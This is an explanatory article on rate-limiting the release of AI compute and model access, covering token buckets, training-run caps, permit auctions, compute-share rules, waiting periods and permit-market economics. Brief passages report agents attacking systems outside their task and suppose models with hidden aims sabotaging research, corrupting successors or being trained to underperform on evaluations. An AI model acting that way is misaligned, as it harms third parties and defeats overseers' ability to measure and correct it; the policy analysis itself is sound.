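# Limiting the Rate at Which AI Compute and Model Access Are Released

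## What does it mean to limit the rate of release?

A rate limit on artificial intelligence (AI) releases computing power, or access to AI models, on a schedule, so that the amount available grows no faster than a set pace. Network engineers have long used such limits to share out data traffic, and governments issue pollution permits in a similar way. The idea gained support in AI policy in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of its rival OpenAI agreed, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

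### Compute, training and frontier models

"Compute" means the computing work that developers use to train or run AI models, or the chips that supply it. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, while chip speed is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. US and Californian lawmakers have both used the figure of 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of chips that performs 10^19 operations a second would do that much work in about 116 days. A cluster half the size would take about 232 days, so having fewer chips slows a large training run but doesn't make it impossible.

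Training builds a model, and for language models it has two main stages. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a vast body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the developer then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own researchers. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

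Chips are easier to count than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical objects. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, and anyone who holds a copy can make another at almost no cost. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that advanced training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers and measure what each chip can do. Very few companies can design or make the most advanced chips, so a regulator has few factories to watch.

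A count of chips does not show how their owners use them. Data-centre operators can infer some of this, because machines serving customers exchange internet traffic constantly, while machines in training mostly read data stored on site. The count also becomes a less reliable measure of capability each year, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

### Thresholds, levels and rates

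People debating AI law often confuse three kinds of rules. Suppose a country holds 100 units of chips. A threshold of 150 would require owners to file reports or run safety tests once holdings pass 150, but they could keep buying. A cap of 150 would stop purchases at that level until lawmakers changed the number. A rate limit of 10 units a month would allow holdings to reach 150 after five months and 220 after a year, with no limit on the total.

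Most AI law consists of thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations for training a model, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act contains another. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also used 10^26, but the governor vetoed it. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and want a mechanism for updating the number.

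*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points to Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. A reply to the post noted that the disclosure covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, and that the largest may have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would now miss some models that advanced the frontier.

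Level caps are rarer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the best-known demand for one, the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. The statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant work, until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

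A rate limit must also specify whether the increase is a constant amount or a constant percentage. For the country with 100 units, ten more a month is 10% growth in the first month but only about 4.5% after a year, when it has 220. Growth of 5% a month would leave the country with fewer units at first (about 180 after a year, against 220) but more later (about 580 after three years, against 460). A law that promised "steady growth" without specifying which kind would not determine how much could be released.

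Anthropic applies several kinds of limit to companies whose software uses its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the lowest standard tier can spend at most $500 in a calendar month. Separate rate limits restrict how much text a customer can send and receive each minute. A "ramp limit" also prevents usage in any minute from exceeding the customer's recent peak by more than a fixed amount, so Anthropic may refuse requests after a sudden jump in usage even when the customer is far below the per-minute maximum. These limits are meant only to prevent abuse and manage capacity, but the distinctions between them also apply to national policy.

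### What a limit can apply to

The most direct way to limit the rate of release is to control the stock of chips. A government can restrict chip sales or buy chips itself. Heim and colleagues raise the idea of a large public reserve of compute, which one government or an alliance would use to adjust the amount of compute in the economy and so the pace of AI progress.

A limit on the size of a training run caps the computation that a company can use to train a single model, but lets the company own any number of chips. Specialised models can stay below such a limit and still be highly capable. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

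Regulators could also cap the share of its compute that a company spends on research into more capable models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative developer that spends 64% of its compute on this research, about a fifth on customers, 4% on screening for misuse and 4% on other research, with 7% idle. A cap on the research share would slow the next model without reducing the developer's total compute. However, the research would be difficult to classify because some safety research also makes models more capable, and Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give.

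One way to limit the rate of release is a waiting period, which bars a developer from using a finished model for a stated purpose until a fixed number of days has passed. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the dates. Limits on chips are easier to check because an inspector can visit the buildings that house them.

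Finally, a developer can limit the number of people with access to a model by opening it first to a few testers, then to selected companies, then to everyone. This slows the model's spread without slowing its development.

All five measures are indirect, since the underlying concern is what models can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a more direct measure based on how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, given as an error score where lower is better. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Kaplan points out that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a limit on the score alone would still let developers add skills at that later stage.

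### The token-bucket rule

A limit of "ten a month" is ambiguous because it does not specify whether someone who took nothing in January may take twenty in February. Calendar limits also allow heavy use around the reset date. With a $500 monthly cap and no other restriction, a customer could spend $500 on the last day of one month and another $500 the next morning.

Computer networks have a standard answer, the token bucket. Imagine a bucket that holds permits (the "tokens"), each good for one unit of use. Permits drop in at a steady rate r. The bucket has room for B of them, and any that arrive when it is full are lost. Each unit of use removes one permit, and a use that needs more permits than the bucket contains breaks the rule. Over any window of length T,

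use ≤ B + rT.

The bucket contains at most B permits at the start of the window, and rT more arrive before the end. Permits cannot be spent before they arrive, so at most B + rT can be spent during the window. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), an internet standard, applies this bound to "all time periods", which closes the calendar loophole because the limit holds for a window that begins on any day.

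Take r = 10 permits a month and B = 30.

| Window | Most that a holder can use | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 + 10 = 40 | 40 |
| 3 months | 30 + 30 = 60 | 20 |
| 1 year | 30 + 120 = 150 | 12.5 |
| 5 years | 30 + 600 = 630 | 10.5 |

r sets the long-run pace, and B limits the size of a surge. After a month at 40, the bucket is empty and would take three months without use to refill.

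A holder cannot recover permits lost while the bucket is full. A holder who starts with a full bucket can use 270 units in two years by drawing every permit, but at most 150 if it sits idle for the first year. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves that, in general, a sender who falls behind the steady rate can never fully catch up. Permit markets that allow unlimited saving, or banking, lack this protection against a sudden rush.

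B also limits how many permits can be used at once, so a project that needs 45 permits on its first day can never start when B is 30, however long its owner waits. If a regulator took the permits for a whole training run from the bucket at the start, B would cap the size of a run. Taking them month by month would let a run of any size go ahead, but slowly.

If ten firms each had a bucket and all surged in the same month, they could together use 400 units that month. A regulator who wants to limit the total would need another bucket for the whole group. Networks sometimes require traffic to satisfy two buckets at once.

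Someone must also decide what happens to a request that exceeds the limit. Network equipment can delay it, drop it, or let it through with a mark that lowers its priority. Similarly, a request for AI compute or model access could be queued, refused, or approved with extra scrutiny. Approving it with extra scrutiny would make the rate limit something like a threshold, because exceeding it would trigger a closer look rather than a delay or refusal.

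The effect of a limit also depends on whether permits cover buying chips or running them. Chips last for years, so the 150 chips that a firm buys in one year are all still in use the next, and permits for purchases restrain only the growth of its compute. Permits for hours of chip use would instead limit how much computing the firm does.

### Why slow the pace?

A cap on the level of AI capability makes sense if some level is dangerous however slowly developers reach it. The case for a rate limit is that danger comes from a gap between what models can do and what everyone else has prepared for. If defenders need a fixed number of months to answer each new ability, the gap is proportional to the speed of development, so halving the speed halves the gap. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic's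 internal data in 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Defenders who had not sped up would have fallen further behind.

The most immediate use of extra time is testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) bases much of his case on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models pursue what people intend) would let developers greatly reduce the risk. Amodei runs a company that sells these models, so his estimate of how much time is enough deserves some caution. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making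 the risk very small would take many years.

Building defences, such as repairing software before attackers find the holes, also takes time. But Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defence. If defenders depend on frontier models, slowing those models also slows the defenders, and the gap may shrink less than a simple calculation would give. Amodei also argues that when people proposed pausing AI in 2023, models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Extra time is therefore most useful when people already have capable models to study.

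Institutions move more slowly than software. A legislature can spend four years on one statute. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the same length of time, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Unlike a single large release, a schedule also leaves room to correct mistakes. If chips or access arrive in monthly amounts, a regulator who sees trouble in March can hold back April's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a sceptic's argument that most of the later problems can wait for an aligned superintelligent system to solve. Someone who accepts that argument would still want time to get alignment right, but would have much less reason to slow down for anything else.

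### The cost of delay

Slower release delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If a limit postpones a cure by a year, the people who need it that year go without it.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) centres his analysis on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. When his models count only the interests of existing people, they often favour accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. This result depends heavily on that restriction, because a catastrophe would also prevent all future lives. In a note to the online version, he warns that a full judgment would have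 to weigh factors that the paper leaves out.

How much delay a limit causes depends on what it restricts. Limits on access keep an existing model from people who could use it today. A cap on the share of compute used for research mostly postpones future models, and may help current users. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative example, a developer cuts capabilities research to about a fifth of its compute, and the share that serves customers rises to about half. A limit on chips restricts both current use and the development of future models.

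Limiting the rate of release also carries political risks. Whoever sets the schedule controls a resource that every large AI company needs. Heim and colleagues warn that such power invites corruption and lobbying and can entrench authoritarian governments. A country that slows down alone may also give its rivals an advantage.

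## Which rate limits have been proposed for AI?

Researchers and AI companies have proposed limits on the size of training runs, the number of chips, the share of compute that goes to research, and the use of new models in that research. A limit needs permits only if it caps a total that many firms share, because someone then has to decide how much each firm gets, and permits record that decision. Limits that apply to each model or company separately leave nothing to allocate or sell, since every firm can comply without taking anything from the others.

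### Limits on the size of training runs

An early proposal, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, appeared on LessWrong in 2023. The maximum size of a training run would grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the maximum would rise by about 58% a year, doubling every 18 months and increasing a hundredfold each decade. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. Growth that would have taken ten years at that pace would take 25 under the target.

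The schedule starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, roughly the size of the largest runs at the time:

log10(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022).

This limit would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 and 10^26 in 2032. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so under it OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release the model. The author accepts this consequence, arguing that an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT and that faster growth would therefore bring little benefit.

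The proposed schedule starts on a past date to discourage stalling. If it started when negotiators signed an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit could get one by delaying the talks. At the growth rate of 2023, each year of delay would have roughly doubled every later limit, because the schedule would have started 3.2 times higher but had one year less of 58% growth. But a past date also makes an agreement harder to reach. One commenter on the post pointed out that everyone without a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The problem has since worsened, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 16 times the 2026 limit.

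A limit on raw FLOP would not account for improvements in method, so the post suggests measuring an "effective training footprint". If a developer builds on an existing model, the new model's footprint includes the old one's. If a developer joins several models into one system, the system's footprint is the sum of theirs. If a new technique cuts the FLOP needed for a given result by some factor, the developer must multiply the footprint by that factor.

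That last adjustment makes the target far stricter than 58% growth sounds. If a better method gives the same results from a third of the compute, each operation counts as three, and the largest permitted run would have to shrink by almost half that year (1.58 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53). Someone would also have to measure every improvement. Commenters suggested using a basket of benchmarks, like the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, but one noted that developers could escape the limit by moving into kinds of tasks the basket didn't cover.

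The post deliberately leaves the choice of policy open and does not propose a permit. It follows the example of the 2°C goal in the Paris climate agreement, which gave countries a shared number before they agreed on how to meet it. Any law based on the post's limit would have to address the number of training runs as well as their size, because a company could train a hundred separate models at the limit in one year.

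Other proposals set a fixed ceiling. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second on running one. A computer working at the second limit would take about 116 days to reach the first. The limit on running speed prevents owners of existing models from running them ever faster by adding chips. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, would set a much lower training limit of 10^24 FLOP (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The 0.2 schedule started at that level in 2022 and would reach Aguirre's ceiling in 2037. Under a fixed ceiling, developers can catch up with the largest permitted model but cannot expect a larger one to be allowed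 later.

### Plan A: auctioned permits for chips and robots

The most detailed permit scheme comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast, and its researchers put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

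Under the plan, participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitor those zones closely, and cap the production of robots and compute. Governments sell permits to the highest bidders, and buyers can trade them freely. The revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

The scenario sets the cap at fourfold growth a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a podcast interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, give a limit of one doubling a year instead. They mention the doubling next to a figure for economic output, which grows by about 85% a year in the scenario by 2032–33, so they may be describing the economy and not the production of chips. The difference is large over a few years:

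| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58-fold (the 0.2 target) | 18 months | 10-fold |
| Twofold | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 3.2-fold (training runs in 2023) | 7 months | 316-fold |
| Fourfold (Plan A) | 6 months | 1,024-fold |

Plan A's cap of fourfold growth a year would do little if countries imposed it on today's industry. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that the compute devoted to frontier models doubles every six months, which is already fourfold growth a year. The cap restricts production in the scenario because AI systems and robots have by then begun to build factories, chips and more robots, and companies would otherwise expand much faster.

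The scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips in 2032. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 5 billion of them running at full speed would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's order in about 20 seconds.

A robot permit costs around $200,000 in that year because the cap makes permits scarce. If a robot costs $50,000 to build and will earn its owner $250,000 over its life, a company can pay up to $200,000 for a permit and still break even. When companies want more robots than the cap allows, they bid the price up towards that amount, and the government collects most of what would have been their profit. At $200,000 each, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American. The scenario's dividend for 2032 is similar, at $45,000, although the government would also sell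 permits for compute and would not sell all 80 million robot permits in one year.

Growiec and colleagues show that the scheme has much the same effect on incomes as a tax on robots and chips whose proceeds the state pays out as a basic income. They argue that the scheme is harder to evade than the tax, especially if inspectors watch the zones, because a company has to buy its permit before it builds. Under either policy, ownership of the robots and chips stays concentrated, since the public receives only a share of the income from them.

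If the government auctions permits to build robots, it chooses the number of robots and bidders determine the price. Under a tax, companies decide how many to build at a price the government sets. A government that cares most about the pace of growth would prefer permits.

Plan A's permits cover building chips and robots but not using them, so the plan relies on a separate rule to control capability. Under the plan, countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts across almost all tasks, while the number of chips running such systems keeps growing.

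This growth makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that countries that resumed the race after some years would have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped, and so would race faster. The plan is therefore to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. Limiting robots supports this, because a country with a large robot workforce could quickly rebuild its chip factories.

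A permit scheme also needs a reliable count of chips. According to the same interview, about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. The remaining chips are mostly a problem for later. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A does not regulate consumer hardware at first. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to roughly double, someone might gather enough of them to train a dangerous model unnoticed. Governments could then extend the permits to consumer chips, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or require permits only for chips without the new design.

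### Permit markets for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a permit market for inference to encourage efficiency. They argue that the industry improves its models mainly by using more resources, which shuts out academics and small companies and increases AI's environmental impact. Under their scheme, a company can profit from using less computation to serve its users.

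The number of permits that a company receives follows the formula

A = O × B × C.

Carbon markets use formulas like this to allocate permits to factories. In these formulas, O is the factory's output, B is a benchmark for emissions per unit of output, and C is a factor that regulators lower as they tighten the cap. For AI, the output would be the work a model does for its users, and the benchmark would be the compute a reasonably efficient company needs per unit of that work.

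With a benchmark of 10 units of compute per task and a factor of 0.95, a company that completes 1,000 tasks would receive 9,500 permits. If its models need only 8 units per task, it uses 8,000 permits and can sell the other 1,500. A competitor with the same output whose models need 12 units per task would have to buy 2,500. Both companies gain from using less compute, because each unit saved means one more permit to sell or one fewer to buy.

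However, a formula based on output is a weak limit on total compute. If the company's output doubled the next year and the factor fell to 0.90, its allocation would rise from 9,500 to 18,000. Regulators who wanted to hold total use steady would have to cut the factor as fast as demand grew. Carbon market regulators accept some of this looseness because they don't want factories to cut emissions by moving production abroad.

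Bornstein and Bedi leave training uncapped. This fits their aims, because a company can lower the cost and emissions of serving users without slowing its next model. But it would be a serious gap in a scheme meant to control the pace of frontier AI development. A company short of inference permits could move its chips to training, which requires no permits, and the cap might then speed up the development of new models.

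Christoph's February 2026 proposal accounts for differences between uses by weighting compute permits by risk, so that a company must hold more permits for an hour of dangerous work than for an hour of harmless work. If regulators gave customer service a weight of 1 and frontier model training a weight of 5, a company with 100 permits could run 100 chip-hours of customer service or 20 of training. Companies would have a reason to choose safer uses, and the permits could still trade at a single price. The difficulty would then lie in assigning the weights, because a company could save more money by getting its work reclassified from 5 to 1 than by any improvement in efficiency.

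### Minimum and maximum shares of compute

Other proposals would let companies acquire chips freely but restrict how they use them. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 that asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed tentative designs for the United States alone. The project's researchers had spent less than a week on the designs and expected to revise them.

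Their central proposal would require each frontier company to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for research into more capable models. Dean and Larsen's illustrative developer spends 64% on research into more capable models and about a fifth on inference for customers. Companies would keep earning revenue, and customers might well get lower prices, since each developer would have to find buyers for far more inference.

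An outside firm could help a developer get around the inference minimum by buying access to the developer's model as an ordinary customer, using it to produce training data, and selling the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the accounts. If the government imposed harsh penalties, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough.

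A harder problem for the safety minimum is that much research makes models both safer and more capable. The proposal would therefore require a company to publish, by default, the results and code from all work done with this compute, with exceptions for material that would reveal a model's architecture, for example. A company could still use the compute to improve its models, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, not judge what each experiment was for.

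However, a company may keep its best models and methods out of any experiment it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems that most need it. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the arrangement seems to work. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to nonprofit safety groups. As an alternative to publication, auditors could confirm that the work concerns safety and estimate how much it would help the company build stronger models.

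The researchers assume that using 25% of the company's compute for published safety research would advance capabilities about as much as using 5% directly for capabilities research. With the 5% that the rule leaves free, capabilities research would have the equivalent of 10% of the company's compute.

A fixed share does not limit the rate of growth, though. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and must cut its capabilities research from 64 units to 5. If its total compute then doubles every year, 5% of the total will pass 64 units in less than four years, or in less than two if the total quadruples every year. The rule causes one large drop in research compute, after which research compute grows as fast as the company's stock of chips. To hold it steady, a regulator would have to halve the permitted share each time the total doubled.

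The AI Futures Project recognises that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, even though time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and capable models can help with safety research. It recommends that the government measure capabilities regularly and adjust the minimums.

In the interview, Kokotajlo suggests a looser division, with 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research and development. The strictest version, an inference minimum of 100%, would amount to a pause, because a company would have to leave idle any chips it could not use for customers. It would be simple to enforce and could serve as a stopgap while officials prepared something better. During the pause, engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might generate large amounts of training data to use when it ended.

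These minimums create no permits that companies could trade. Each company's research allowance depends on its own total compute, so under the 70/25/5 division it gains 5 units of capabilities research for every 100 units of compute it adds. A small laboratory with excellent researchers but few customers could not buy spare research capacity from a large company, so the rule could favour companies that already have many customers.

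Calero proposes a hard cap on research compute and a progressive tax below it, with a rate that rises as a company uses more. For example, a company might pay 10% on its first 100 units and 50% on the next 100, and be forbidden to use more than 200. Most companies would decide for themselves how much research was worth the tax, and the cap would stop a very rich company from paying to go faster. The tax would also raise revenue without an auction. However, a company could lower its rate by splitting its research among subsidiaries, unless the law treated them as one company.

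### Waiting periods for new models

A waiting period targets the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, and Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months for any model that conducts or assists AI research.

The effect of a wait depends on its length and on how fast research moves. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build a new model with the help of its latest one, and does nothing during the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens each cycle from 60 days to 74, or by about a quarter. A 90-day wait lengthens it to 150 days, and a nine-month wait to about 330. If AI speeds up research so much that the work takes only 10 days, the 14-day wait more than doubles the cycle, and the nine-month wait makes it about 28 times as long. In practice, researchers would keep working with older models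 during the wait, so the real delays would be shorter, but their proportional effect would still grow as research accelerated.

The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development can easily accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. Compared with minimum shares of compute, the nine-month rule allows faster progress while models are weak and slows it more once they are strong, which is closer to what the group wants.

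The wait has two further purposes. A model with hidden aims might sabotage research or train its successor to share those aims, and the wait delays when a model capable of this takes part in research. The wait could also give outsiders time to discover a new model's faults and prepare for its effects. Companies can now use a model internally for months before they release it, but under the nine-month rule they could sell it to the public well before their own AI researchers could use it.

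Auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research, which could be hard when, for example, an engineer asks a new model to fix a program used both to serve customers and to run experiments. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A law would also have to define what counts as a new model. If every small update restarted the waiting period, a company would lose months whenever it corrected a fault. But if updates never restarted it, a company could finish a weak model, wait out the period, and then add the important abilities.

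Each model becomes eligible once it is old enough, and no company's model delays another's. A wait cannot be traded, saved or borrowed. Two companies' equally old models would become eligible at the same time however many chips each company owned, although the company with more chips could run more copies afterwards.

### Limits on capability and risk

Some proposals try to limit capability or danger directly. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on superintelligence. A flexible limit can tighten when evidence of danger appears and loosen when precautions improve, but companies are less sure what they will be allowed to do in a year. Officials also need some measurement to decide when to change the limit.

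One possible measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The AI Futures Project would use an index of this kind to adjust its compute minimums, and raises the possibility of barring any model above a certain score from AI research. Raising the permitted score over time would make this a rate limit on capability. A company could evade the limit by training a model to do badly on the tests. Auditors might catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to see if hidden ability appears, or by using AI systems to search the company's research records for signs of the evasion.

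The group's preferred long-term design limits the risk itself. Outside assessors with the same kind of access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and forbid any company from exceeding a maximum, such as 1% a month. With three companies at that level, the combined risk would reach about 40% after 17 months. The group thinks the United States, acting alone, could reduce the total risk to about that level while staying ahead of China, compared with the 75% it assumes for development at full speed.

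The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% monthly risk is extraordinarily high. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. The project still thinks companies would find a 1% limit hard to meet, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

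Unlike a limit on speed, a risk limit would let a company develop faster if it used a safer type of model or monitored its systems more closely. A company that caught a model trying to corrupt its successor would have to withdraw that model. But a risk limit depends on the assessors' judgement, and no one can check an estimate of existential risk against past cases. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder under a rule that sets the same compute shares for everyone.

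## How does a release schedule change when firms buy, hold and use permits?

When a government sets one cap for many firms and lets them trade permits, the permits acquire a price, which affects when firms use them. Economists worked out most of the theory for pollution. Compute differs from pollution in many ways, but in both cases the government fixes a supply and firms compete for it. The theory assumes that firms can resell their permits.

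### The price of a fixed supply

Suppose the government releases 100 permits this year, each good for one unit of compute, and that demand follows

P = 200 − q,

where q is the number of units that firms want to use and P is the price in dollars. The unit that firms value most is worth almost $200, and the hundredth is worth $100. At a price of $90, firms would want 110 permits, and those who missed out would offer more. At $110 they would want only 90, and sellers would have to cut the price. The market settles at $100.

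This price is the same whether the government sells the permits or gives them away. A firm that received a permit free still gives up $100 by using it instead of selling it. Every firm therefore uses compute only for work worth at least $100 a unit. Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, credit the economist David Montgomery with the full analysis in 1972. A government that knows nothing about individual firms can hold total pollution to any level it chooses, and trade ensures that firms reach that level at the lowest cost. However, the permits go to whoever will pay most, and a firm may pay a great deal for a use that is dangerous to everyone else.

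If demand grows and supply does not, the price rises. With 100 permits again next year and demand of P = 320 − q, the price would be $220.

### Banking and borrowing

Suppose firms can now bank permits and the interest rate is 10%. A trader who buys a permit for $100 this year and sells it for $220 next year makes 120%, far more than the 10% from lending the money. Traders therefore buy permits to hold, which raises this year's price, and sell them next year, which lowers next year's price. Saving permits remains profitable until the price is expected to rise by exactly the rate of interest. *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996) derived this result for firms that can both bank and borrow permits. Economists call it Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who studied how the owners of exhaustible resources such as oil decide when to sell.

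Two conditions determine what happens in the example. Next year's price must be 1.1 times this year's, and use over the two years must add up to 200. If firms use q units this year, they have 200 − q left for next year, so

320 − (200 − q) = 1.1 × (200 − q)

120 + q = 220 − 1.1q

q = 100 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 47.6.

Firms bank more than half of this year's permits. If the government let them bank only 20, they would bank all 20, because next year's price of $200 would still be well above the $132 needed to make banking worthwhile.

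| Banking rule | Use, year 1 | Use, year 2 | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | $100 | $220 |
| At most 20 permits | 80 | 120 | $120 | $200 |
| Unlimited | 47.6 | 152.4 | $152.4 | $167.6 |

Banking, or saving permits for later, steadies the price by letting use surge. With unlimited banking, the price rises by 10% and use more than triples, whereas without banking the price more than doubles and use stays flat. A surge matters little for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does much the same damage whichever year it enters the air, but it defeats a limit meant to control pace.

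Unlimited banking also means that the release schedule has little effect on when firms use permits. The government could release 60 permits and then 140, or all 200 on the first day, and firms would still use 47.6 and then 152.4. Any two schedules with the same total produce the same market outcome if both always release permits by the time firms want to use them. Hasegawa and Salant illustrate this point and trace it to the economist Susanne Schennach. In the example, the schedule would affect use only if the government released fewer than 47.6 permits in the first year.

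Firms gain from banking because it moves compute to a year when they value it more. In the example, unlimited banking is worth $2,619 to them in today's money. Banking 20 permits is worth $1,618, or 62% as much, because the first permits they move bring the largest gains. If each year's compute does harm in dollars equal to the square of the number of units, the same compute does more harm when it is concentrated in one year. Unlimited banking then adds $5,488 of harm, about twice what firms gain, while banking 20 permits adds $800, about half of what they gain.

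A government could achieve that second result without banking, by releasing 80 permits and then 120. Growth that officials can foresee belongs in the schedule, so banking is useful mainly for changes they can't foresee. *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?* (Cason, 2010) describes laboratory markets in which people traded permits for profit and then learned that they needed more or fewer than they had planned. Without banking, prices fell by as much as 90% or rose by up to 50% late in a trading period, but they moved much less when traders could bank permits.

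Borrowing moves permit use to an earlier year. If the higher demand came in the first year instead of the second, firms would borrow 67.6 permits from the second year and use 167.6 in the first. Without borrowing, they would use 100 each year and the price would fall from $220 to $100. Free banking therefore keeps the expected price from rising faster than the interest rate, while a ban on borrowing lets it rise more slowly or fall.

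Borrowing is the greater danger for a limit on pace because the surge comes before anyone has had time to prepare. It also relies on the borrower to cut back later, but a developer that expects one large training run to give it a decisive lead has little reason to worry about a shortage of permits afterwards.

Hasegawa and Salant point out that real programmes check firms' permits only once a year or even once every three years, so even where the law forbids borrowing, a firm can pollute first and get permits later. With an annual check, a developer could use a whole year's compute in January. A regulator who wants to control the monthly pace has to check permits every month.

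Even without a race, the timing that suits firms may not suit society. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms free to move permits between periods will often produce too much output and damage early and too little later. This happens because firms shift permits between periods until the permit price rises at the rate of interest. Suppose the interest rate is 10%, demand is P = 200 − q in both years, and the government releases 100 permits each year. Firms then use 104.8 units in the first year and 95.2 in the second. If each extra unit used in a year does more harm than the one before, an even split would do less harm overall.

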